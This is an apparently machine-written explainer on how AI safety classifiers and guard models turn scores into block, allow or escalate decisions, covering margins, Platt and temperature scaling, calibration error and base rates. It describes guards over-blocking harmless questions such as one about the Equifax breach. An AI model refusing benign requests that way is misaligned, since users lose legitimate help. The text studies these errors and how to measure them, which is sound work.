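# Margin, Calibrated Probability and Other Measures of Confidence in AI Safety Classifiers

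## What a safety classifier outputs and what is done with it

A safety classifier, or detector, is a model that scores a text for harm or attack. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms place such classifiers around their main model to catch messages such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an attempt to recruit someone into fraud. The text can be a user's prompt, the main model's reply or a document that the model is about to read. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys these systems, which it calls "guardrails", and sorts them by whether they act before the main model runs, while it runs or after it has answered. Under the paper's definition, a guardrail either allows or blocks a text, and a block replaces the reply with a refusal. Many deployments add a third option, escalation, which passes the message to a more compute-intensive classifier or a human.

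Most safety classifiers output a number before they make a decision. The number is usually between 0 and 1, and vendors often call it "confidence".

### From a message to a score

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives "Explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited the Apache Struts vulnerability" as an example of a harmless question that looks like an attack, since it is about a past incident but uses the vocabulary of someone breaking into a server. A classifier first turns the message into a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), then converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1. A logit of 3.5 becomes 0.97, 0 becomes 0.5, and −3.5 becomes 0.03. If the Equifax question gets a logit of 3.5 and the operator blocks everything above 0.5, the service blocks a harmless question.

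The sigmoid adds no information. It preserves the order of the scores and turns any number, even a random one, into what looks like a probability. Any meaning the 0.97 has must come from how the classifier computed the 3.5. Four classifier designs are common.

The simplest safety classifier is a fine-tuned small language model with a scoring layer on top. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Polish. An encoder with 124 million parameters turns the text into a list of 768 numbers, and a linear layer turns those into five logits, one for each category of harm (hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm). Each logit passes through its own sigmoid, so one text can score high on several categories. Volunteers rated every text. Unusually, the model learned to predict the share of raters who objected, so a text that 66% of them called hateful has a target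 of 0.66 instead of a plain yes.

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It writes its verdict as a word, and just before it writes, it holds a logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, take the logit u of "unsafe" and the logit s of "safe", ignore all the others and renormalise:

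p = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^u shows that p equals σ(u − s), an identity that *PSRT* (2025) also uses for its guard model. The difference between the two logits therefore has the same role as the single logit in the first design. With u = 2.1 and s = −1.4, the difference is 3.5 and the score is again 0.97. Renormalising also hides how much weight the model gave to the two words together, because their scores add up to 1 even if the model gave almost no weight to either.

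A confidence of 0.97 may be ordinary for a guard model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, plotted the confidence of several guard models on the same test set. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most predictions fell between 90% and 100%.

The third design, the activation probe, uses the main model's activations instead of a second language model. The activations are long vectors of numbers that the main model computes as it processes a message, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe multiplies each vector by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the message and adds a constant to get the logit. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

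Last, an operator can give a general-purpose language model a written instruction to judge the message. Some prompted judges, such as the one Kramár and colleagues tested, return only a verdict. Others, such as those in *Safety-Flag* (2026), also give a confidence from 1 to 10. *Safety-Flag* computes a second confidence from the probabilities of the two answer options when the model's provider reveals them. The provider of gpt-5.4-mini, one of the models in the study, does not, so only the stated confidence is available for that model.

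The confidence numbers that a model writes are coarse. On four classification datasets, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that a model's stated confidences took at most 12 distinct values. Using the probabilities of the digits, rather than just the digits themselves, raised this to at least 630. With only 12 values, an operator has about a dozen possible cut-offs, and perhaps none of them gives the desired error rate. Token probabilities can also be too uniform to distinguish cases. *VERDI* (2026) found that 99.4% to 100% of them were above 0.999 when judges answered in a structured format on summary-quality and fact-checking tasks. These were not safety tasks, but structured output is just as common in moderation.

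### From a score to an action

The threshold, or operating point, is the score at which the action changes. Wang and Li offer settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the message that scored 0.97 exceeds all three. They also argue that a rival guard, Qwen3Guard, cannot have an adjustable threshold because it writes its verdict as structured text. This claim seems too strong, since *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets a threshold on a Qwen3Guard score.

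Cloud providers tend to convert a classifier's score into a named level, which determines the action. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes four levels, from negligible to high, and the customer picks the level at which blocking starts. In one of its sample outputs, the filter blocks a reply with a probability score of 0.954 (high) for dangerous content and a separate severity score of 0.434 (medium). The two scores can differ because a text may be very likely to be mildly harmful, or unlikely to be harmful but severely harmful if it is. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar system. A filter set to "low" strength blocks only what the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence, while a filter set to "high" also blocks what it rates as harmful with medium or low confidence.

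Some policies use the scores to measure doubt as well as harm. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla, refuses a prompt if the probability of the class "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it measures doubt as 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, and sends the prompt to review if the result is at least 0.45. It allows all other prompts. This escalation rule works as intended only if the doubt score is high when the classifier is likely to be wrong.

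OpenAI is more cautious in the guide to its moderation service. It describes each category score as the model's confidence and lists filtering, human review and intervention against accounts as possible uses, but it tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic blocking decision. It also says that policies built on the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the underlying model. A threshold of 0.8, for example, may no longer be suitable after an update.

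### Error rates and ranking

At a given threshold, a classifier's false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate, though either may stay the same.

Wróbel and colleagues' first release flagged text about crime too readily, and they attribute the whole difference between it and the second release to a corrected threshold. On real user prompts, the correction cut the small model's false-positive rate from 1.20% to 0.63%. On a set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, it also reduced the share the model caught from 70.2% to 55.7%.

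Choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues used explicit weights: 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a benign security question like the Equifax one. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.71% of short benign security questions. A classifier therefore has a separate false-positive rate for each kind of benign traffic, even when the kinds look much alike. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set seven monitors to flag exactly 1% of harmless prompts from one public collection of chatbot conversations, and the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second collection.

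Researchers often prefer a measure that needs no threshold, such as AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same under the sigmoid or any other order-preserving transformation. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), which tests guards on instructions to robots, reports AUROC for this reason, alongside error rates at a recalculated threshold.

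A classifier can have a perfect AUROC and still lead to bad decisions. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages. For gambling harm in English, the service's risk score had an AUROC of 1.000, meaning that every harmful case scored above every harmless one and some cut-off would have made no mistakes on that set. The service's recommended actions still missed 14.4% of the harmful cases, because the rule that turned scores into actions was too lenient.

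### One harmful message in ten thousand

Unlike the error rates and AUROC, precision (the share of flags that are right) depends heavily on the base rate (the share of all traffic that is harmful). The base rate can be very low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

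Imagine a service that receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. That is also one in 10,000. Its filter catches 90% of the harm and flags 0.1% of benign messages, which would be an excellent result for most of the classifiers above. In a day it produces roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
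| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Of 1,090 flags, 90 are right, or 8%. A flag is still informative, because it multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 900 (the 90% of harmful messages caught divided by the 0.1% of benign messages flagged). But the odds before the flag were 1 to 9,999, so they rise to only about 1 to 11. For half of the flags to be right, the filter could flag only 90 benign messages a day, about one in 11,000. OpenAI compares its own detection problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

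Test sets conceal this because they contain a much larger share of harmful messages than real traffic does. In Tuzhykov's audit, where about half the cases were harmful, 95.7% of the flags for social engineering in English were right. With the same error rates and harm at 1% of traffic, about 18% would be. *Baszta* (2026), which describes another Polish classifier, has the same gap in its comparison of published results. One of its test sets is 43.7% harmful and another is entirely harmful, while a few percent of the real traffic that Wróbel and colleagues sampled was harmful. A small version of Qwen3Guard had a precision of 11.4% on that traffic, against 77.7% for Bielik Guard. Bielik Guard's precision would be much lower in the million-message service, where only 100 messages a day are harmful. At its false-positive rate of 0.63%, the service would get about 6,300 false alarms a day, and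 fewer than 2% of its flags could be right even if the filter caught every harmful message.

Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on what is done with the flagged messages. A team of reviewers can read 1,090 messages a day and find the 90 that are harmful. A rule that suspends accounts automatically would act on all 1,090, including about 1,000 innocent messages.

### Four readings of 0.97

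The Equifax question, which scored 0.97, is one of the 1,000. An operator could interpret that score in several ways.

A score of 0.97 could be only a rank, meaning that this message looks more harmful than one with a score of 0.90. It could be a frequency, so that 97 of every 100 messages with this score are harmful. That can't be true of the flagged messages as a whole in the example, since 92 of every 100 are harmless. Someone could also take 0.97 as a guarantee that the procedure behind the label is right at least 97% of the time. Or it could indicate agreement, if it is the average of several classifiers' scores that were all close to 0.97.

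Vendors' descriptions do not settle whether a classifier's scores are probabilities. Google Cloud calls its score a probability and, in the next sentence, a confidence. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes older OpenAI documentation as warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". Liu and colleagues left moderation services out of their calibration study for the same reason.

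Each reading has a measure that is meant to make it exact. Margin is the signed distance of a score from the decision boundary, here 3.5 in logits if the threshold is 0.5. A calibrated probability is a score that matches the observed frequency of harm among inputs that receive it. A conformal set is a set of labels, built using held-out data, that contains the true label with a probability chosen in advance. Ensemble disagreement is how much several classifiers' scores differ for the same input.

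A human reviewer who reads the Equifax question can see within seconds that it is harmless, whatever the 0.97 means. An automated policy allows, blocks or escalates based on the number alone, so its designers need to know which of these interpretations of the number they can rely on.

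## Margin: how far an input lies from the decision boundary

Margin is the easiest measure of confidence to obtain, because the classifier has already computed it. At a threshold of 0.5, the Equifax question has a margin of 3.5 in logits, so its logit would have to fall by 3.5 before the decision changed. Whether that indicates strong confidence depends on the classifier and on the definition of "margin".

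### What people mean by "margin"

The simplest margin is the input's logit minus the threshold's logit, so it changes whenever the operator moves the threshold. At Wang and Li's threshold of 0.7, which is 0.85 in logits, the Equifax question has a margin of 2.65. At their threshold of 0.3, the margin is 4.35 for the same message and model.

A geometric margin measures distance in the space of activations. A linear probe's logit is z = w·x + b, with activations x, weights w and a constant b. The points where z = 0 form a flat boundary, and x lies at a distance of z / ‖w‖ from it, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A logit of 3.5 is therefore a distance of 1.75 if the weight vector has length 2, but 7 if it has length 0.5. The idea comes from the support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap to the training examples. *Random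 Forest Calibration* (2025) describes SVM scores as signed distances from the decision boundary.

For classifiers with more than two classes, "margin" often means the gap between the top two scores. Suppose a guard model gives a message 0.48 for "unsafe", 0.44 for "controversial" and 0.08 for "safe". The gap is only 0.04, but it doesn't affect the decision if the operator blocks both unsafe and controversial messages. With two classes, the gap between their logits equals the size of the ordinary margin at a threshold of 0.5.

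Finally, the margin can be the size of the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. For a linear probe whose input is the activation vector, this equals the geometric margin. But users send text, and changing one word may move the activations much further than rewriting a whole sentence. A large logit therefore doesn't guarantee that many words must change to flip the decision. Finding the smallest edit exactly is also impractical. If each word in a 50-word message has 10,000 possible replacements, there are 500,000 ways to change one word and more than 100 billion ways to change two.

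Learning theory uses a version of the margin that depends on the correct label. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Comment*, define it as y·f(x), where f(x) is the classifier's output and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If +1 means harmful, the Equifax question has a margin of −3.5, because it is benign but the classifier puts it well inside the harmful side. Training adjusts the classifier to make this margin large. When the classifier is in use, the operator doesn't know y and so sees 3.5 rather than −3.5.

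### The size of a logit is partly arbitrary

Doubling all of a probe's weights and its constant raises its apparent confidence without changing its ranking of inputs or its AUROC. The Equifax question's logit rises from 3.5 to 7, and its score from 0.97 to 0.999. Every logit keeps its sign, so no decision at a threshold of 0.5 changes. Decisions at other thresholds also stay the same if the operator doubles the threshold in logits.

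Margins from two different classifiers are therefore not comparable. If one guard gives a message +3.5 and another gives it −2, a rule that picks the verdict with the larger margin may just be favoring the guard with the larger weights. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked the difference between the logits of compliant and refusing words as chat models wrote their replies. They note that a positive value does not mean the same thing for Qwen as for Llama, so they place each value on a scale where 0 is the average for harmful prompts and 1 is the average for benign prompts in the same format.

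Dividing by ‖w‖ cancels out the doubling, but it doesn't make distances comparable between two models. Their activations can differ in typical size and in number of dimensions, so the same distance can mean something different in each.

### Hinge loss and logistic loss

Whether an output can be turned into a probability depends partly on the loss function, the penalty that training minimises. Let η be the true chance that a message is harmful, given everything the classifier can see about it. Two common penalties for an output f are:

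- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − y·f)
- logistic loss: ln(1 + e^(−y·f))

SVMs use hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side by at least 1.

If 60% of an ambiguous kind of message are harmful (η = 0.6), the average hinge loss for outputs f between −1 and 1 is 0.6(1 − f) + 0.4(1 + f), or 1 − 0.2f. This falls as f rises to 1. Above 1, the harmful messages add no loss and the benign ones add more as f grows, so the average loss rises. The best output is therefore 1. For a much clearer case with η = 0.95, the average loss between −1 and 1 is 1 − 0.9f, and the best output is again 1.

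In general, the best output under hinge loss is the sign of 2η − 1, which is +1 if harm is more likely than not and −1 if less likely. Bartlett and colleagues write that SVM outputs asymptotically contain no information about the class probabilities.

Under logistic loss, the slope of the average penalty is σ(f) − η. The penalty is lowest where the slope is zero, which is where σ(f) = η, so the best output is the log-odds, ln(η / (1 − η)). That is 0.41 for η = 0.6 and 2.94 for η = 0.95, and the sigmoid turns these back into 0.6 and 0.95. Zhang, Dai and Jordan (2012), in *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods*, set out these results side by side, along with one for squared hinge loss, which also preserves η:

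| Loss | Best output | If η = 0.6 | If η = 0.95 | How to recover η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | sign(2η − 1) | 1 | 1 | Not possible |
| Squared hinge | 2η − 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | (f + 1) / 2 |
| Logistic | ln(η / (1 − η)) | 0.41 | 2.94 | σ(f) |

Hinge loss is enough for a system that blocks whatever is more likely harmful than not, but it is the wrong choice if the system should block inputs at a 0.95 probability of harm and send them for human review at 0.6.

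These results describe the best possible output, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. A real SVM trained on limited data produces many different values, and they usually contain some information about η. Logistic loss can instead fall short of its ideal. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2020) proves that minimising it recovers η if and only if the model can represent η. A linear probe can't do this if the true log-odds are not a linear function of the activations. It then learns the best approximation it can, and its sigmoid output may be wrong even with unlimited data.

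Most modern safety classifiers use logistic loss or its multiclass version, so the hinge result rarely applies to them directly. But it shows that a classifier can make the best possible decisions even when its margins give no information about how likely each decision is to be right.

### Platt's repair

Platt (1999) proposed a way to get probabilities out of an SVM. Training the same kind of classifier on likelihood would have produced them directly, but the result would no longer have been sparse, meaning that it would have depended on far more of the training examples. Platt instead kept the SVM and added a second step:

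p = 1 / (1 + e^(A·f + B))

The numbers A and B come from minimising logistic loss on labelled examples. If A = −1.5 and B = 0.3, an output of 2 becomes a probability of 0.94. An output of 0 becomes 0.43, so the SVM's boundary need not be where harm is 50% likely. *Probability calibration*, in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, warns against fitting on the examples that trained the classifier, since this would introduce bias. Lin, Lin and Weng's *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* later supplied a fitting algorithm that provably converges and avoids numerical difficulties in the original.

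The formula makes sense if the scores of each class follow a bell curve and the two curves have the same variance. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) shows that the true probability is then exactly a sigmoid of the score, with a slope equal to the distance between the two averages divided by the variance. Suppose harmful and benign messages are equally common, with average logits of 2 and −2. If both curves have a standard deviation of 2, the slope is 1, and a message with a logit of 3.5 has a 0.97 probability of being harmful. If the standard deviation is 4, the slope is 0.25, and the probability is 0.71.

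When the variances differ, the formula gains a squared term and the true curve is no longer a sigmoid. For example, the averages could stay at 2 and −2 while the benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the harmful ones 2. A message with a logit of −2 is then about 6% likely to be harmful, but one with −6 is 33% likely, because benign scores almost never fall that low. Platt's formula can't represent this curve, which falls and then rises, because a sigmoid can only do one or the other.

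How much this matters depends on the classifier. According to *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015), the best curve is often far from a sigmoid, and using a sigmoid loses the most when there is enough data to learn the curve's real shape. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, warns that Platt's method can't fix overconfidence when its input is already a probability, because the sigmoid pushes values away from the middle. In one of the survey's neural-network examples, the method made calibration worse in several regions.

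Converting the probability back to log-odds first avoids this problem, since a small slope can then pull extreme scores towards 0.5. For models that push their scores to extremes, *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) tests both this variant and one that replaces the straight line in log-odds with a smooth curve. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Platt's method converges to a well-calibrated predictor as the held-out dataset grows.

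As long as A is negative, Platt's method preserves the order of the scores. It can map a score of 0.97 to a different probability, but a classifier that ranks the Equifax question above a real attack will still do so after calibration.

### What a margin is good for

An operator can use uncorrected margins to rank messages and to set a threshold with a chosen false-positive rate. To flag 1% of benign messages, the operator scores 10,000 of them, sorts the scores and puts the threshold at the 100th highest. This requires no harmful examples and no estimate of η. If someone doubles all the logits, repeating the procedure doubles the threshold and flags the same messages.

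The accuracy of the result depends on the sample. With 10,000 benign messages and a target of 1%, the true false-positive rate is probably between about 0.8% and 1.2%. With a target of 0.1%, only 10 messages determine the threshold, and the true rate could easily be 0.05% or 0.15%. Both ranges assume that future traffic resembles the sample.

Engineers often call this procedure "calibration", which causes confusion. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), a paper on limiting the computation language models spend on reasoning, describes a threshold as "well calibrated" on one dataset when it works as intended there. A threshold can be well calibrated in this sense while the scores around it are useless as probabilities, and a classifier with accurate probabilities may have a threshold that flags far too many benign messages. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in another sense,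 for aligning a model's 0–9 grades with a written safety policy. When a vendor says that a guard is calibrated, the customer should ask whether that refers to the threshold or to the probabilities.

### When every score is 0 or 1

A threshold is only adjustable if the scores differ. Guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can produce scores that are almost all the same. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one such guard with ResponseGuard, which produces a score directly. Both check a chatbot's replies, including replies about images.

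The two guards are about equally good at their default thresholds, with F1 scores of 76.6 for the reasoning guard and 77.3 for ResponseGuard. F1 combines precision and recall (the share of harmful inputs caught). But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, and when it was limited to flagging 1% of benign inputs, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

Saturation is damaging because the top-scoring messages can no longer be ranked. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 80% of harmful messages and 5% of benign ones. A threshold of 1 flags 5% of benign messages, and any higher threshold flags nothing. To flag only 1% of benign messages, the operator would have to pick one in five of the top-scoring messages at random, which would catch just 16% of all harmful messages. The guard may be quite accurate overall, but it places a blatant attack and the Equifax question equally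 far from the boundary.

ResponseGuard's scores had a more useful spread. ResponseGuard computes how similar a conversation is to a few learned examples of safe and harmful content. Its logit is the difference between the two similarities and is limited by design to between −10 and 10. Its scores matched its accuracy fairly well, with an expected calibration error of 4.3%. When it abstained on the half of cases with the lowest confidence, its error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest.

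Despite these numbers, ResponseGuard's default threshold doesn't suit every use. When it checked replies sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. An operator can at least raise the threshold in small steps. Na tested only one reasoning guard, so the comparison doesn't establish that all of them saturate.

Other experiments had similar results. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), a text-only study, found that a small classifier caught 44.8% of harmful inputs at a 1% false-positive rate, while a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The two had different architectures, which might explain part of the gap. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the same fine-tuned Llama model with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy but cut recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0%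 to 13.8%.

Chegini and colleagues also measured the probability of "unsafe" after each token of the reasoning. For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99%. On average, it rose steadily in the cases that became false alarms, so these errors ended up looking as certain as correct verdicts. Na is sceptical that the reasoning affects the verdict much, since regenerating it changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Both findings could be true, because false alarms are a minority of all inputs.

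Saturation does little harm if the classifier is rarely wrong. On CovidQA, a dataset for detecting made-up answers to questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model's false-positive rate on this dataset was already low, at 2.4%.

Converting saturated scores back to logits helps only if the scores still rank the inputs in their original order. Na points out that recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the ranking, so no order-preserving rescaling can improve it. But rounding can destroy the ranking. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so logits of 7 and 15 both give a probability of 1. An operator should therefore store the difference between the logits rather than the probability.

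A model's verdicts can be near-binary even without rounding. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which tests yes-or-no verifiers for AI agents with long-term memory, replaced approximated probabilities with exact ones. This changed none of 120 decisions by a Gemma model and one of 33 by a Qwen model, and the paper concludes that near-binary verdicts are a property of the model. It tuned a log-odds threshold for Qwen, whose scores were graded. For Gemma and Llama it took the more probable answer, which leaves no way to adjust the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

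Asking a model to state its confidence works less well than using its token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues measured the average recall of the reasoning model QwQ-32B at a 1% false-positive rate. Stated confidence gave 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, while token probabilities gave 16.8% and 30.6%. On several datasets, recall with stated confidence was zero, probably because stated confidence takes so few distinct values. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain worked better, raising recall with reasoning on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%.

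*SelfGrader* gets a graded score by asking a model to rate a prompt from 0 to 9 and averaging the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives 50% to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 5, the score is 6.9. *SelfGrader* then asks how benign the prompt is and combines the two results.

### Margins inside the model

A guard's final verdict is not the only place to measure a margin. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own activations, and a probe can measure a margin at every one of them. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, did this for nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. They defined the margin at each layer in three ways:

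- **Class means:** the distance to the average harmful prompt minus the distance to the average safe one.
- **Neighbours:** the average distance to the eight nearest harmful prompts minus the average distance to the eight nearest safe ones.
- **Linear boundary:** the logit of a logistic regression trained on that layer.

In all three, a positive number means the prompt is on the safe side. A final classifier combines 39 summaries of these margins, such as the lowest margin and the share of layers on the harmful side.

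Using every layer raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.955. The improvement was larger at a 3% false-positive rate, where operators need it, with recall rising from 56.4% to 64.3%. Most of the useful information came from which side of the boundary the prompt was on, how far away it was, and for how many layers. Summaries of these facts alone reached an AUROC of 0.954, while summaries of how the margin moved between layers reached 0.900.

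The best definition of margin depended on whether the benchmark had been used for training. Sim and Park measured how far apart the safe and harmful prompts were, relative to the spread within each group. On the training benchmarks, margins from the linear boundary separated the two groups by 2.7 units, and margins based on the class means separated them by 1.0. On unseen benchmarks, the linear margins kept an average of 43% of their separation, while the class-mean margins lost none. On the three hardest unseen benchmarks, class-mean margins alone caught 37.5% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 33.8% for linear margins and 29.1% for the full probe, which used all three kinds of margin.

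## Calibrated probability: scores that match observed frequencies

An operator can rank messages by margin without knowing how many of those near the top are harmful. A calibrated probability supplies that number, because it matches the observed frequency of harm. In symbols, for every score p:

P(harmful | score = p) = p

The equation describes groups of messages, not individual ones, so a calibrated classifier could give the harmless Equifax question a score of 0.97, provided that only 3 in 100 messages with that score were harmless. Calibration does limit the harmful share of messages below a threshold. For example, fewer than 10% of the messages that score under 0.1 are harmful. But most of the harmful messages could still score below the threshold, so limiting the false-negative rate requires a different kind of guarantee.

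### Calibrated harm and calibrated confidence

Much of the research on guard models instead measures whether a guard's confidence in its chosen label is calibrated. Liu and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the label the guard chose. With two labels, this is the larger of p and 1 − p, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both give a confidence of 0.9. A guard is calibrated in this sense if, for example, 90% of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right, whichever label it chose.

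A guard can pass this test with inaccurate probabilities of harm. Suppose it gives 100 messages a score of 0.9 and another 100 a score of 0.1. Eighty of the messages scored 0.9 are harmful, and none of those scored 0.1 are. All 200 verdicts have a confidence of 0.9, and 180 of them are right, so the errors at the two scores cancel out and the confidence is perfectly calibrated. But an operator who blocks the messages scored 0.9 and expects one false alarm in ten will get two.

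If the probabilities of harm are calibrated, the confidence is calibrated too, because "harmful" verdicts at 0.9 and "safe" verdicts at 0.1 are each right 90% of the time. Calibration of the harm probabilities is therefore the stronger property, and the one an operator needs when deciding what to block.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the scores and the observed frequencies. To compute it, a researcher sorts the scores into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of harmful messages, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of messages:

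ECE = Σ (messages in bin / all messages) × |share harmful − average score|

For confidence, the share of correct verdicts replaces the share of harmful messages. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a benign one. Here are both measures for an invented classifier that gives 1,000 messages one of four scores:

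| Score | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap | Sum of (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 18.9 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25.0 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 26.0 |
| 0.03 | 600 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 28.7 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.049 (ECE) | 98.6 |

The ECE is 4.9% and the Brier score is 98.6 / 1,000, or 0.099. Replacing each score with the share of harmful messages in its row (0.97 with 0.80, for example) would reduce the ECE to zero, but the Brier score would only fall to 0.094. Nearly all of the Brier score comes from rows that mix harmful and benign messages. If 60% of the messages in a row are harmful, no single score can be close to both 1, the correct value for the harmful messages, and 0, the correct value for the benign ones.

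Suppose a classifier ignores the messages and always answers 0.20, the base rate. Of the messages with that score, 20% are harmful, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. It is also useless, because it can't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is worse than that of the miscalibrated classifier in the table, at 0.16 against 0.099. But Brier scores are only comparable on the same data. In the service where one message in 10,000 is harmful, always answering 0.0001 would give a near-perfect Brier score of about 0.0001.

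Log loss, which logistic training minimises, penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the score of a benign message from 0.97 to 0.9999 increases its Brier penalty only from 0.94 to 1.00, but its log loss rises from 3.5 to 9.2. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE, Brier score and log loss for 13 guards. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same average ECE (12.7% and 12.6%), but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4 probably makes some mistakes with extreme confidence, which an operator could not tell from the ECE.

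ECE also depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. The F1 scores also differ, at 66.1 and 78.8, so the model made different decisions in the two tests. One possible reason is that Lek and colleagues used its "strict" mode. Customers therefore can't learn much about their own set-up from an ECE in a vendor's documentation.

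### Three ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling, the standard repair, comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

p′ = σ(z / T)

To find T, the operator collects labelled messages that the classifier did not train on, computes their logits and picks the T that gives the lowest log loss. This takes a fraction of a second because there is only one number to find. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. With T = 2.5, the Equifax question's logit falls from 3.5 to 1.4, and its score from 0.97 to 0.80.

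Temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, because the logit of 0.5 is zero. If only 20% of the messages scored 0.5 are harmful, Platt scaling can correct the score because it learns a shift as well as a scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as Platt scaling with the shift fixed at zero.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. The operator sorts the labelled messages by score and gives each a starting value equal to its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives both their average, repeating this until the values never fall. For six messages with labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score, it merges the third and fourth and returns 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The resulting staircase can match almost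 any rising curve, but each step needs enough messages to give a reliable frequency. *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) treats isotonic regression as a more general form of histogram binning, which replaces every score in a fixed bin with the observed frequency there. Isotonic regression also learns the bin boundaries.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The operator gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard gave a space a 75.5% probability of being safe, which leaves 24.5% for unsafe. To correct a message with a 40% probability of being unsafe, the operator divides each probability by its value for the space, which gives 0.40 / 0.245 = 1.63 for unsafe and 0.60 / 0.755 = 0.79 for safe. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a 67% probability of being unsafe.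 This is the same as subtracting the space's logit from the message's logit, so contextual calibration shifts every logit by the same amount, whereas temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number.

### Why recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged

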